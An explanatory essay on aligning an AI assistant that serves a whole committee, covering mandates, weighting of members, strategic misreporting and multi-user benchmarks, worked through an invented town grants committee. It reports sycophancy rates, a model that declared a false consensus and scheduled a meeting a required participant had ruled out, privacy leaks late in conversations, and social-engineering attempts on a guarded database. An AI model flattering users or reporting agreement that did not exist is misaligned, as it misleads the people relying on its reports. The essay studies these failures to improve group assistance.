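# Aligning an AI that serves a deliberating group

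## What changes when an AI serves a committee instead of one user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a program that produces text) that its developer has trained to be useful to the person typing. Committees, boards and project teams now use such assistants for joint work, which may include summarising a discussion, prompting a silent member to speak, or drafting text that everyone will sign. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people it serves intend. This is already hard with one user, and it is harder with a committee because the members may intend different things but all receive the same reply. Work on this problem draws on social choice theory (the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision), older research into how human groups talk and decide, and recent experiments that place language models in live discussions.

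### How an assistant learns to satisfy one user

In one stage of training an assistant, developers show the model many examples of a user's instruction paired with a good answer, and the model learns to produce similar answers. In another, they ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a second model that predicts people's preferences by giving each answer a single score, and adjust the assistant until its answers score highly. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace the single-user habit to both stages, because the examples have only one user role, so several people's words have to be merged into it, and a single score cannot show that an answer pleased Ana and displeased Dora.

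Developers state their aims in similar terms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, sets the goal of building models that stay "faithful to human intent". This goal gives a model much less direction when it serves five people who want different things than when it serves one person with a single intent.

This training is known to cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 quarrels posted on a Reddit forum, paired each with a version told from the other side, and asked four models whether the teller was at fault. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 82.3% of the pairs through the developer interface and in 43% through the consumer chat window. ChatGPT's rate, by contrast,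 was 24.2 points higher in the chat window. A model can tell both sides they are right if they ask separately, but members of a committee read the same answer, so the assistant has to disappoint somebody or say something that neither side had in mind. The study tested one user at a time, so it doesn't show which member a model would favour in a shared conversation.

### A town grants committee

In an invented case, five members of a town grants committee, Ana (the chair), Ben, Chidi, Dora and Emil, discuss whether to pay for repairs to a youth centre. Ana asks how to close the committee's budget deficit, and Dora asks which service young people would lose. The discussion runs to 600 words.

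| Member | Words spoken | Share of the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (chair) | 300 | 50% |
| Ben | 150 | 25% |
| Chidi | 90 | 15% |
| Dora | 45 | 7.5% |
| Emil | 15 | 2.5% |

Suppose an assistant serving a committee of five is told to do what the user wants. It could obey whoever typed last, the chair, or the majority, or it could look for something all five accept. These rules give different results, and the instruction does not specify which one to use.

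An AI that serves a committee can't assume that there is a plan every member will accept. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) contains the standard objection to looking for what everybody accepts, applied to humanity at large. If "human values" means only what satisfies every individual's preferences together, the resulting set is effectively empty, because people value conflicting things. A committee of five is far smaller, and may well find a plan that all its members can live with.

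The alternative is to trade one member's wishes against another's, and here some notation helps. With one user, the assistant picks the action *a* that makes that user's satisfaction *u(a)* as large as possible. For *N* users, Yang and colleagues write the task as choosing the *a* that makes the sum

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

as large as possible, within limits set by rules on authority and on who may see what. Each *U* measures how well the action serves one user, and each *w* is the weight which that user's satisfaction carries. The weights come from outside. No amount of attention to what the members want will supply them, since the members' wants are already in the *U*s. With equal weights each member of the grants committee counts for 0.2. If the weights follow the word counts, Ana has 0.5, as much as the other four together and twenty times Emil's 0.025, though nobody on the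 committee voted for that. The sum also makes sense only if Ana's gain and Dora's loss can go on one scale, which is itself a matter of dispute in social choice theory.

Models have trouble with conflicting requests even when they are told how to prioritise them. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces where rank and the organisation's overall goal settled every conflict, so each case had a right answer. The share of instructions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol carried out correctly fell from 94.2% when users' requests agreed to 86.8% when they clashed. Qwen3.5-397B's share fell from 92.4% to 82.0%, while GLM-5.3's fell by only three percentage points. A committee whose members have equal votes has no such ranking, so the benchmark probably shows the easier version of the problem.

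Some researchers try to replace the single score used in training with several. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys methods that fit a separate reward to each individual or to each cluster of people who judge alike. Those methods suit a service with many separate customers. If each member of a five-person committee had a well-fitted personal assistant, the committee would have five replies but still need one text.

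### Disagreement over facts, aims and the question

How much an assistant can do about a disagreement depends on what the members disagree about.

Ben may think the centre's roof will last another five years while Chidi expects it to fail this winter. This is a factual disagreement that a surveyor could settle. The assistant can help here much as it would help a single user, by finding the evidence and stating how uncertain it is.

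Now suppose that everyone accepts the surveyor's report, but Ana still puts a balanced budget first while Dora puts an open youth centre first. They disagree over aims, so more evidence will not resolve the dispute, though a compromise or a vote might. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that in formal models with several people to serve, no single objective can satisfy all of them at once. An assistant that announces the best answer to such a dispute has picked a side, even if its tone is balanced.

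Ana and Dora may also differ over what the question is, even when they agree on the facts and care equally about sound finances and young people. If Ana is asking how to close the deficit, the repair is a cost to cut, delay or charge for. If Dora is asking which service young people would lose, the deficit is a limit on what the committee can do, and the options include another building or another funder. A listener can easily miss this disagreement because each woman's remarks make sense as answers to her own question.

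An assistant can easily miss it, because assistants normally work on the question they receive. Klem and Peters measured this habit too, again with one user at a time. They gave the models 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and used another model to score whether each reply accepted or challenged the writer's account. ChatGPT accepted the account 29.9 points more often in the consumer chat window than through the developers' interface. Gemini showed a small difference in the opposite direction, so the habit varies by product. A committee that tests a model through one interface and uses it through another may find it more deferential to the asker than expected.

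Real disputes mix all of these kinds of disagreement. A rough way to sort them is to ask whether members would still disagree if they believed the same facts, and then whether they would list the same options.

### Terms

A principal is a person or body whose instructions the AI should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. This definition follows *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes principals from people whose interests count but who give no instructions. When Claude translates for somebody, that person is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not, although Claude should be honest and considerate towards both. Similarly, the teenagers who use the youth centre are not principals. The assistant should care about how the committee's decision affects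 them, but they do not direct its work. Somebody has to decide whether the principal is Ana, each of the five members or the committee as a body.

The mandate records that decision. It defines the AI's job in the group by stating whom the AI serves, what it may do, and who may change these terms.

A framing is a way of putting a question, including what the group is to decide, which options count and which considerations are relevant. Ana's question and Dora's question are two framings of the same agenda item.

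Deliberation is discussion in which members exchange reasons and may change their minds before deciding. Aggregation uses a rule, such as a majority vote, to turn their separate preferences or judgements into one group result. A committee that argues for an hour and then votes has done both. An assistant that collects five written opinions and computes a winner has only aggregated, because no member has had the chance to persuade another.

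*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work on human facilitators to distinguish two ways an AI can intervene in a discussion. A process intervention shapes how the group talks, such as by keeping time, setting an agenda or inviting Emil to speak. A content intervention adds a fact, argument, proposal or opinion, such as the fact that a neighbouring town repaired its centre with a lottery grant.

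### The roles an AI can hold

Committees already know these roles from the people who fill them.

| Role | What the AI does | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taker | Records and summarises the talk | What members later take to have been said, and whose points survive |
| Facilitator | Helps the group discuss well without deciding for it | Who speaks, on what and for how long |
| Mediator | Drafts or proposes terms that people who disagree could accept | Which compromises the group considers, and in what words |
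| Adviser with a view | Supplies arguments and recommends an option | What members believe about the merits |

Researchers have tried versions of all four. Alsobay and colleagues mention summarising tools, the "Habermas Machine" (a system that drafts consensus statements on political issues and revises them over several rounds), and models that play devil's advocate against the view a group is settling on. In their own experiment, the model was a facilitator. They told it to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a running score of the pros and cons, and they gave it no information about the options.

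That last instruction shows how hard it can be to separate process from content, because whoever records the pros and cons has to decide what counts as a pro. If the assistant lists "saves money this year" as an advantage of delaying the repair but leaves out "the Friday club closes", it has influenced the discussion of the merits without stating an opinion.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a real donation budget among three charities, some with an AI facilitator and some without. The facilitators did not significantly raise agreement within the groups, but they shifted some charities' shares of the budget by up to 5.5 percentage points. This is steering, which happens when an AI's presence changes what a group decides, whether or not anyone intended it. The analysis was exploratory,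 and the shift did not appear for every charity. Even so, a committee that appoints an AI as "just a facilitator" can't assume the AI won't influence its decision.

### When the summary follows the volume of talk

Even note-taking can put quieter members at a disadvantage. Suppose the grants committee asks its assistant for a 100-word summary, and the assistant gives each member space in proportion to how much they said. Ana gets 50 words, Ben 25, Chidi 15, Dora seven or eight, and Emil two or three. Dora's share is enough to include her question, "Which service would young people lose?", but not to explain why it matters.

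The opening sentence does more damage than the word limit. Ana, the chair, asked her question first. Suppose Ben and Chidi simply answered it. Then 540 of the 600 words, or 90%, concern the deficit, and only 60 concern Dora's question, even if Emil spoke up for her. An assistant that reports what the members said most will write that the committee considered how to close its deficit, list the savings Ben and Chidi proposed, and perhaps add that one member raised the effect on young people.

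Every statement in that summary is true, but Dora's question now appears as a consideration under Ana's. Ben and Chidi answered Ana's question, and nobody asked them whether it was the right one. Only one person proposed each question. If the summary sets the agenda for the next meeting, the committee will have adopted Ana's framing without deciding to. Ana's position and the habits of groups explain why she spoke half the words, but that is a separate matter.

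Real models may not summarise in such strict proportion. The nearest studies did not vary how much each person said, but they suggest that summaries represent less common views poorly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two policy questions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model tested represented this self-described minority less well in its summaries. For one of the questions, tariffs, the paper attributes this to the small number of minority responses.

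Asking an AI to be fair may not be enough to correct bias in its summaries. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise debates of the European Parliament and found that the summaries tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. Explicitly telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not remove this bias. It helped more to have the model summarise each speech separately, under fixed headings such as the issue raised, the position taken and the proposal made, and then combine the results, although differences by party and language remained.

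For the grants committee, that method would list "the deficit" as the issue Ana raised and "what young people would lose" as the issue Dora raised, so a reader would see at once that there were two questions. It would also give Emil's 15 words an entry of the same standing as Ana's 300. Not every committee will want that. Equal entries are also a choice about how to weight contributions, and the committee should make that choice.

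That choice belongs in the mandate, so the mandate comes first. Next the committee agrees on the question it will answer, because the question determines which facts and options matter in the discussion. The discussion produces one or more drafts, and the members need a way to choose between them. If all the drafts answer Ana's question, even a fair vote cannot select an answer to Dora's. Members who reject the chosen text need help stating their dissent, and the committee needs a way to test whether the assistant has favoured the chair or the most talkative member.

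## Deciding whom the AI answers to

A mandate has to specify whom the assistant answers to. The grants committee could have its assistant answer to the office that installed it, to Ana as chair, to all five members equally, or to the committee's own written rules. It could also tell the assistant to give weight to the teenagers who use the youth centre.

### Five possible mandates

Suppose the town's finance office pays for the assistant and writes its standing instructions. The office has a fair claim to direct the assistant because it signed the contract, answers for any leak of personal data and can fix the settings when something goes wrong. But members may never see those instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that users may be unaware of a developer's messages to the model, and that users and developers may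 have different goals. In the worst case, the finance office tells the assistant to prefer whatever saves money this year, and members don't realise that every summary is biased towards delaying the repair.

It is simpler for the assistant to answer to Ana, because committees already let a chair direct the clerk and one person's instructions seldom contradict each other. But Ana is also a member with her own view. If the assistant works for her, she can have it describe the meeting as a discussion of savings. Dora's question is then left out of the record, and next month the committee votes on which saving to make.

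Equal service suits a committee whose members have equal votes, and Emil would get as much help as Ana. It fails when instructions conflict. If Ben wants less about the roof and Chidi wants more, an assistant with no rule for choosing between members may write something vague enough to offend nobody, such as that the committee "recognises the importance of sound finances and youth provision". The repair could then go unordered and the roof could fail in January. Equal service also makes no exception for a member who ought to stand aside, so Ben would keep an equal say over the assistant even if his brother owned the firm bidding for the work.

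The committee's rules can deal with both problems, because most committees have rules on voting and conflicts of interest. Members accepted these rules before anyone knew who would gain from them in this dispute. An assistant that answers to the rules follows Ana while she runs the meeting and follows the majority once the committee has voted. It does badly when the rules are bad or have gaps. Three members could vote to keep minority objections out of the minutes, and the assistant would comply. Rules written for human clerks are also unlikely to cover who may edit an AI's summary, so the assistant would have to interpret them, which would give it more power than anyone intended.

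The teenagers who would lose the Friday club have no seat on the committee, which is the argument for an assistant that looks after their interests. But they have given it no instructions, so at worst it would invent their views from whatever its training text contained about teenagers. Dora would gain an ally whom nobody elected. The teenagers might actually prefer a new centre nearer the bus station, and they would have no way to correct the assistant. It would be safer for the assistant to point out that the decision affects absent people, ask what the committee knows about their wishes, and leave the members to find out.

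The committee's rules look like the best starting point, mainly because they can include the good parts of the other mandates. They can put the chair in charge of the meeting and the finance office in charge of data security, and they can require a question about absent people. They also need to include a protection for minorities that a bare majority can't remove, and to state clearly what the chair may tell the assistant to do.

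### What a chair may tell the assistant to do

One proposal gives the chair authority over procedure but not over how the assistant reports other members' views. Someone has to decide who speaks next, but that person doesn't also need to decide what another member meant. Members who want to hold the chair to account also need a record that she doesn't control.

The proposal handles the obvious abuse well. If Ana types "write that we all agreed to look for savings", the assistant should decline, because Ana is also describing Dora's view, and Dora did not agree.

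Other instructions are harder to classify. "Keep it to 100 words" is procedural, but a tight limit can leave room for Dora's question and not her reason. Ana should be able to set a length if every member's position fits, and the assistant should tell her when it doesn't. "Dora was off topic, so leave her question out" is even harder to classify because chairs do rule remarks out of order, but whether Dora was off topic depends on whose question the committee was discussing. Ana can stop the discussion for tonight, and the record can show that Dora asked the question and Ana ruled it out of order.

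Sometimes the chair has a good reason to change the summary of what somebody said. Emil may have named a family that uses the centre, and Ana may want the name removed. A strict version of the proposal would forbid this. Marking the deletion in the summary, along with the reason and who asked for it, solves the problem.

People can still have the final say over the minutes when the assistant refuses the chair's corrections. Each member can correct the entry on their own view, and when the committee approves the minutes, it can settle disputes about what happened. Otherwise, a chair might object that a machine has the final say over minutes that she signs and whose errors she answers for. Members could also abuse their power to make corrections. Dora might improve on what she said at the meeting, so her later additions should carry a label. With these amendments, the split seems workable and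 leaves Ana everything she needs to run a meeting.

### Why the weights come from outside the model

The weighted sum in the previous section was a simplified form of the model that Yang and colleagues use. In full, the AI chooses the action *a* from the set *A* that makes

w₁U₁(a; C₁, p₁) + w₂U₂(a; C₂, p₂) + … + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N)

as large as possible, subject to *a* ∈ *F*(C_share, Π).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the grants committee |
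|---|---|---|
| *a*, *A* | An action, and the set of all actions open to the AI | Sending a particular summary, or keeping a remark private |
| *N* | The number of users | Five |
| Uᵢ | How well the action serves user *i*, counting task success, privacy and preferences | How far a summary satisfies Dora |
| Cᵢ | User *i*'s private context | Dora's confidential note that a school may lend a room |
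| pᵢ | User *i*'s level of authority | Ana's position as chair |
| wᵢ | The priority weight on user *i*, zero or more | 0.2 each, if members count equally |
| C_share | Information that the participants share | The surveyor's report |
| Π | The explicit policy on precedence and access | The mandate |
| *F* | The set of actions the policy permits | Summaries that keep Dora's note private |

The policy Π contains two kinds of hard rule. Under a precedence rule, the AI may not satisfy a user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking user. Under an access rule, it may reveal what is in Dora's private context only to people the policy authorises. These rules apply before the AI adds up the users' preferences, so it may not leak Dora's note even if the other four all want to read it.

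Yang and colleagues describe the weights as "externally specified", and an example shows why they have to be. Suppose the committee has three options, and the assistant knows exactly how each member rates them from 0 to 10.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chidi | Dora | Emil | Weighted sum, equal weights | Weighted sum, weights by words spoken | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the repair | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.2 | **7.0** | 0 |
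| Repair in full now | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 | **6.4** | 3.9 | 2 |
| Patch the roof | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.9 | **5** |

The same ratings produce different winners depending on the weights or the rule. The full repair wins if all members count equally, and delay wins if they count in proportion to how much they said. If the committee drops the sum and judges each option by its least satisfied member, patching wins.

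The assistant cannot settle how much each member should count just by asking the members. Ana might say that the chair should count double, and Emil might disagree. The assistant would then have five opinions about weights and would need weights to combine them. To avoid this, the committee, or the council that set it up, must already have fixed how its members count. An assistant that infers equal weights because each member has one vote is still taking those weights from the committee's rules.

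### Why members may misreport what they want

Real assistants don't know members' true ratings and have to rely on what members report. With equal weights and honest answers, the full repair totals 32 points, patching 28 and delay 21. Ana can't make delay win, but she can stop the full repair by reporting 10 for patching and 0 for the full repair. Patching then wins by 32 to 30, and she gets an outcome she privately rates 6 instead of one she rates 2. Dora can retaliate by reporting 0 for patching, which cuts its total to 27, below the full repair's 30.

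In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose payoffs it doesn't know at first and learns from what the person does. A single person has no reason to mislead the robot, because both want the same outcome. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem that arises with several people. The robot pursues some total for the group while each person pursues their own payoff, so a misleading demonstration may benefit the person who gives it.

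In their model, a person's overall payoff is

α × (payoff from one's own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (payoff from what the robot then does).

The number α measures how much the demonstration matters in itself. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to the case where α is small. A procedure that involves no chance can give everyone a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person choose.

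Committee talk comes close to having a small α, since Ana loses almost nothing by saying that she hates the full repair. With three options open, any rule the committee adopts will give some member a reason to misreport in some situations, unless one member decides alone. This is a reason for the AI to answer to the chair, though doing so has a serious drawback. The theorem shows only that members could sometimes gain by lying, not that they will lie, and colleagues who have worked together for years may notice if Ana suddenly becomes enthusiastic about patching.

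People seem to be more tempted to mislead an assistant when their preferences conflict. Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people who each showed a robot one path across a grid of 30 squares. The squares had three features, and one of the simulated people valued the first two. An honest path worked best for this person when the partner valued only the first feature, but when the partner valued only the third, the researchers' solver found a misleading path that did better. This toy example covers only two pairs of people, but it suggests that an assistant should be more careful with ratings from Ana and Dora than from Ana and Ben.

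People have less reason to misreport their preferences when doing so has bad consequences for them. In another version of the game, people operate the robot themselves before it takes over and receive the payoff from each choice, so anyone who pretends to like a bad option has to live with it for a while. Fickinger and colleagues found that this reduces the share of situations in which people benefit from misreporting. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe a procedure of this kind in which honesty is the best strategy, no one dictates the outcome, and more than two outcomes remain possible. It relies on people first doing work that rewards them and reveals what they want.

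Most committees have no such stage. A rough substitute is to ask what a member would give up. Dora, for example, might give up another grant she had hoped to fund this year. The mandate should also bar the assistant from collecting ratings and announcing a winner on its own initiative.

### Defaults in the laboratories' documents

If a committee writes no mandate, the AI developer's defaults determine whom the AI answers to. Under the chain of command in the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system-level instructions, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Within a level, a later message overrides an earlier instruction it contradicts.

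That rule makes sense for one person, who may ask for a long report and then decide on a short one. It works less well when several people share one user role and only their names tell them apart, as in the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested. Suppose Dora asks at 8.10 for a summary that opens with the effect on young people, and Ana asks at 8.55 for one that opens with the deficit. The assistant could treat Dora's request as withdrawn. This would favour whoever speaks last, who at the end of a meeting is often the chair. The ordering rule alone doesn't require the assistant to recognise from the names that Dora hasn't changed her mind, but a capable model may do so, particularly as OpenAI also wants models to respect the intent behind an instruction.

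If only Ana has an account and she pastes in a transcript of the meeting, her typed request is the only user instruction in the conversation. Under the Model Spec, quoted text has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. So if Emil said "please record my objection" at the meeting, the assistant can summarise his remark without treating it as a request to follow.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command and a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The later-message rule has therefore probably survived in some form, although the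 guidance on context might help a model recognise that it is hearing from five people rather than one user who keeps changing their mind. A committee can check whether the rule still applies by having two members give contradictory instructions, first in one order and then in the other.

The chain of command also provides a remedy, because developer instructions outrank user messages. A mandate placed at the developer level should take precedence over anything Ana types at 8.55.

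Anthropic deals with shared use more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, which allows an operator (the business or person who sets Claude up for others to use) to tell Claude how to prioritise different users and what authority to give them. One user might direct Claude on a project's design and another on its resources, as in a complex human organisation. This fits the arrangement in which Ana controls the timetable and Dora controls the entry on her own view. Somebody still has to tell Claude about that arrangement, and that arrangement doesn't settle what happens when two members have equal authority over the same thing.

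Anthropic also forbids operators to turn Claude against users' basic interests, though they may restrict how it helps users. This rule would bar a finance office from ordering Claude to deceive the committee, but probably not from telling it to concentrate on costs, so members still need to be able to read the instructions.

These documents describe the companies' aims. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour in the document, so a model could do better or worse on conflicts between users.

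### How well models follow a stated ranking

Muses-Bench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, tests such conflicts more closely. It has three scenarios, with simulated employees as the users.

In the first scenario, several people with different stated levels of authority give the model instructions at once. For example, a chief executive may want to halt a project while an engineer wants to continue it and blog about it. The model has to choose which instructions to follow based on each person's authority and the organisation's overall goal. In a separate set of cases, it has to carry out the instructions. In the second scenario, the model guards something like a salary database. It has a list of authorised people, and others try to get access by falsely claiming permission, pleading urgency or playing a role. In the third, the model has to find a meeting time that suits every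 required participant, and in half the cases people reveal their constraints only when asked.

The four models with the highest averages, out of 26, scored as follows.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
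| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

The 26 models don't include the flagships that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026, which may do better.

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it often failed to give people information they were authorised to see. Claude-Sonnet-5 was more forthcoming, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. An assistant that keeps a committee member's secret early in a meeting may therefore reveal it later.

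Some models lost far more accuracy to conflicting requests than those in the previous section. Claude-Haiku-4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. All of these scores measure obedience to a ranking the researchers wrote. Yang and colleagues call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that others can audit, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They also warn that building in seniority alone may entrench whoever already has power. A high score shows that a model could reliably obey Ana if the committee ranked her first, but not that the committee should do so.

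The researchers also checked whether job titles interfere with the ranking. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models they tested performed as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 6.7 points, so it was probably relying partly on seniority. An assistant serving a committee might likewise defer to someone because of the title "chair", even where the mandate gives that title no authority.

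The meeting scenario is closest to a committee of equals, because every participant's wishes have the same weight and all required participants must be able to attend. It was also the hardest scenario for most of the stronger models. When the researchers kept the same calendars but let a single organiser speak for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models they tried, so much of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people. In one case, Llama-3-70B, an older model, declared a consensus and scheduled the meeting for 10.30 on Wednesday, even though a required participant had said that time was impossible.

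Writing the rules into the prompt does not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues gave four models a list of who held what authority and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B's score rose by 7.3 points, Claude-Sonnet-4.5's fell by 5.8, and the changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were too small to distinguish from chance. A committee should therefore test its mandate on the model it intends to use.

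*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) instead leaves enforcement to ordinary software wrapped around the model. Before the model receives any input, the software looks up what each user may know and whose instructions take priority. The model then writes to each user separately, without access to the other users' histories, and a final check replaces any reply that contains forbidden information with a refusal. In tests with four models on Muses-Bench, the system protected restricted information under every type of attack and raised accuracy at following instructions by up to 48.9 percentage points.

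This is an attractive design for access rules, and a committee could use it to protect Dora's note. It is less suited to deciding whose goals take precedence, because Harness-MU treats the core goals of the highest-ranking users as conditions that every action must meet. If Ana alone has the top rank, her goals bind the other four members. If all five share the top rank, every member's core goals become conditions. Then if Ana insists on a balanced budget this year and Dora insists on keeping the Friday club open, there may be no action that meets both conditions. Software can enforce a ranking that the group has already settled, but members with equal votes need their own way to resolve such a conflict.

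### A mandate for the grants committee

The following text would go into the developer-level instructions, and software would enforce its privacy clause where possible. The text makes the committee as a whole the AI's principal. It most strongly protects how the AI reports members' views, because a majority or a chair would be most tempted to change that.

1. The assistant works for the grants committee as a body, under the committee's standing rules. Ana, Ben, Chidi, Dora and Emil have one vote each.
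2. The chair decides the order of speakers, the timetable, and the length and deadline of summaries. Each summary must have room for every member's position.
3. Each member may correct the assistant's report of their own view, and the assistant labels later additions. No one else may reword or remove it, except to protect someone's privacy or comply with the law. The assistant marks any such deletion and names the person who asked for it.
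4. If members give conflicting instructions on any other matter, the assistant does not follow the most recent one. It describes the conflict to the committee and waits for a decision.
5. The assistant does not report agreement until every member has confirmed it. It does not turn ratings into a decision unless the committee has voted for a method.
6. The assistant keeps private messages private unless the sender agrees to share them.
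7. The finance office may set rules on security and data protection, and may not instruct the assistant on the merits of a grant. Every member may read all standing instructions.
8. When a decision affects people who are absent, the assistant asks what the committee knows about their wishes. It does not speak for them.
9. The committee may change this mandate by majority vote, with effect from the next meeting. Changes to clause 3 or to this clause need the consent of all five members.

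## How a chair or a talkative member comes to dominate, and what an AI adds

Even if a mandate gives five members equal standing, one of them may still get their way at most meetings. With or without an AI, groups tend to follow the chair and the most talkative member, and to rely on information everyone already has. An assistant that reads the discussion can pick up these tendencies and add others from its own training.

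### Facts that only one member knows

In a hidden profile, a group's combined knowledge shows that one option is best, but each member's own knowledge favours another. Suppose Ben, Chidi and Dora know eleven equally weighty facts between them about the youth centre, seven for repairing the roof now and four for delay. All three have read a finance paper containing the four facts for delay and one for repair. Each also knows two facts for repair that the others don't. So each arrives with four reasons to delay and three to repair. Stasser and Titus (1985) used the same seven-to-four pattern to explain the problem in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*.

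If the members shared every fact, the facts would favour repair by seven to four. Stasser and Titus predicted that groups would fall well short of sharing everything. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up, and people mostly argue for what they already prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member independently mentions any delay fact they know with probability 0.3 and any repair fact they know with probability 0.2. If *n* members know a fact and each mentions it with probability *p*, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is 66% for each delay fact, which three members know, and 20% for a repair fact that only one member knows.

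| Average count | Repair now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the three members hold between them | 7 | 4 |
| Facts each member knows before the meeting | 3 | 4 |
| Different facts that somebody mentions | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Mentions, including repeats | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Facts each member knows after the meeting | 3.8 | 4 |

The members leave with delay still slightly ahead. But delay got twice as many mentions, so anyone judging by the discussion alone would think the case for it was far stronger.

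Stasser and Titus tested their prediction on students, who met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, everyone read everything. In the rest, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the four students together had all eight. The researchers warned every group that members might have different information. A won in 83% of the 18 fully informed groups and in 18% of the other 38.

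Discussion did little to correct the students' impressions. In the groups the researchers had tilted towards B, 61% of students favoured B beforehand and 75% did afterwards. The researchers also split the early support between B and C, expecting the disagreement to draw out more facts, but A did no better. The seven groups that chose A despite the scattered information all happened to start with at least two members who preferred A. A committee therefore can't count on disagreement to bring out what only Dora knows, especially if nobody else starts on her side.

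The tendency of groups to dwell on what everyone already knows is called shared-information bias. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found it again in groups of three deciding which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much of the unshared information they discussed. Drawing out that information is therefore an obvious job for an AI, though in the live experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, an AI facilitator got groups to share more without significantly changing their decisions.

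### Speaking time and the look of leadership

Ana spoke half the words at the grants committee, and that alone may make her seem more like a leader. According to the babble hypothesis, people who talk more in a group are more likely to be seen as its leader, largely regardless of what they say. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020) reports that speaking time predicted who emerged as a leader in small groups, even after the analysis accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. The analysis also allowed for the possibility that something else made people both talk more and look like leaders.

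In *Speaking Time and Leadership* (2021), Neil MacLaren reports that speaking time is far more closely associated with leadership ratings than scores on cognitive ability or personality tests are. Gender was a distant second, and men received higher ratings than women even after accounting for how much more men talked.

Some of this has a harmless explanation. A person who opens the meeting, sums up the background, asks questions and hands out tasks will probably speak more than anyone else, and is in fact leading. Some of Ana's 300 words come from chairing the meeting. But MacLaren also cites research in which people who talked enough seemed to be good leaders even when what they said was unhelpful, and evidence that getting a person to speak more raises their later ratings. If so, inviting Emil to speak could improve his standing as well as the discussion.

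Members who say the same amount might still not have equal standing in the group. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) introduces a newer study, *Signaling with babble?*, which tested the hypothesis again with a different group task. Its results suggest that gender differences in who emerges as leader may come partly from how listeners interpret speech, not only from how much each person says. So an assistant that reports that Ana and Dora each contributed 150 words has measured only part of the problem.

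### Status and the voting rule

The voting rule also affects who speaks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put students and other local people into groups of five and asked each group to choose the most just way of redistributing money. The choice would apply to what the group's members earned later in the session. The researchers varied the number of women from none to five and rolled dice to decide whether a group would use majority rule or had to be unanimous. They randomly assigned people to the resulting twelve combinations, so talkative people were unlikely to cluster in any one of them.

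Women spoke less than men and seemed less influential, but the gap disappeared when a group with few women had to decide unanimously and when a group with many women decided by majority. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that under unanimity every member can block the decision, so the group has a reason to hear from the minority. Unanimity also helps men when they are outnumbered, and they may use it to talk more than their share, which would explain why it doesn't help women who are in the majority.

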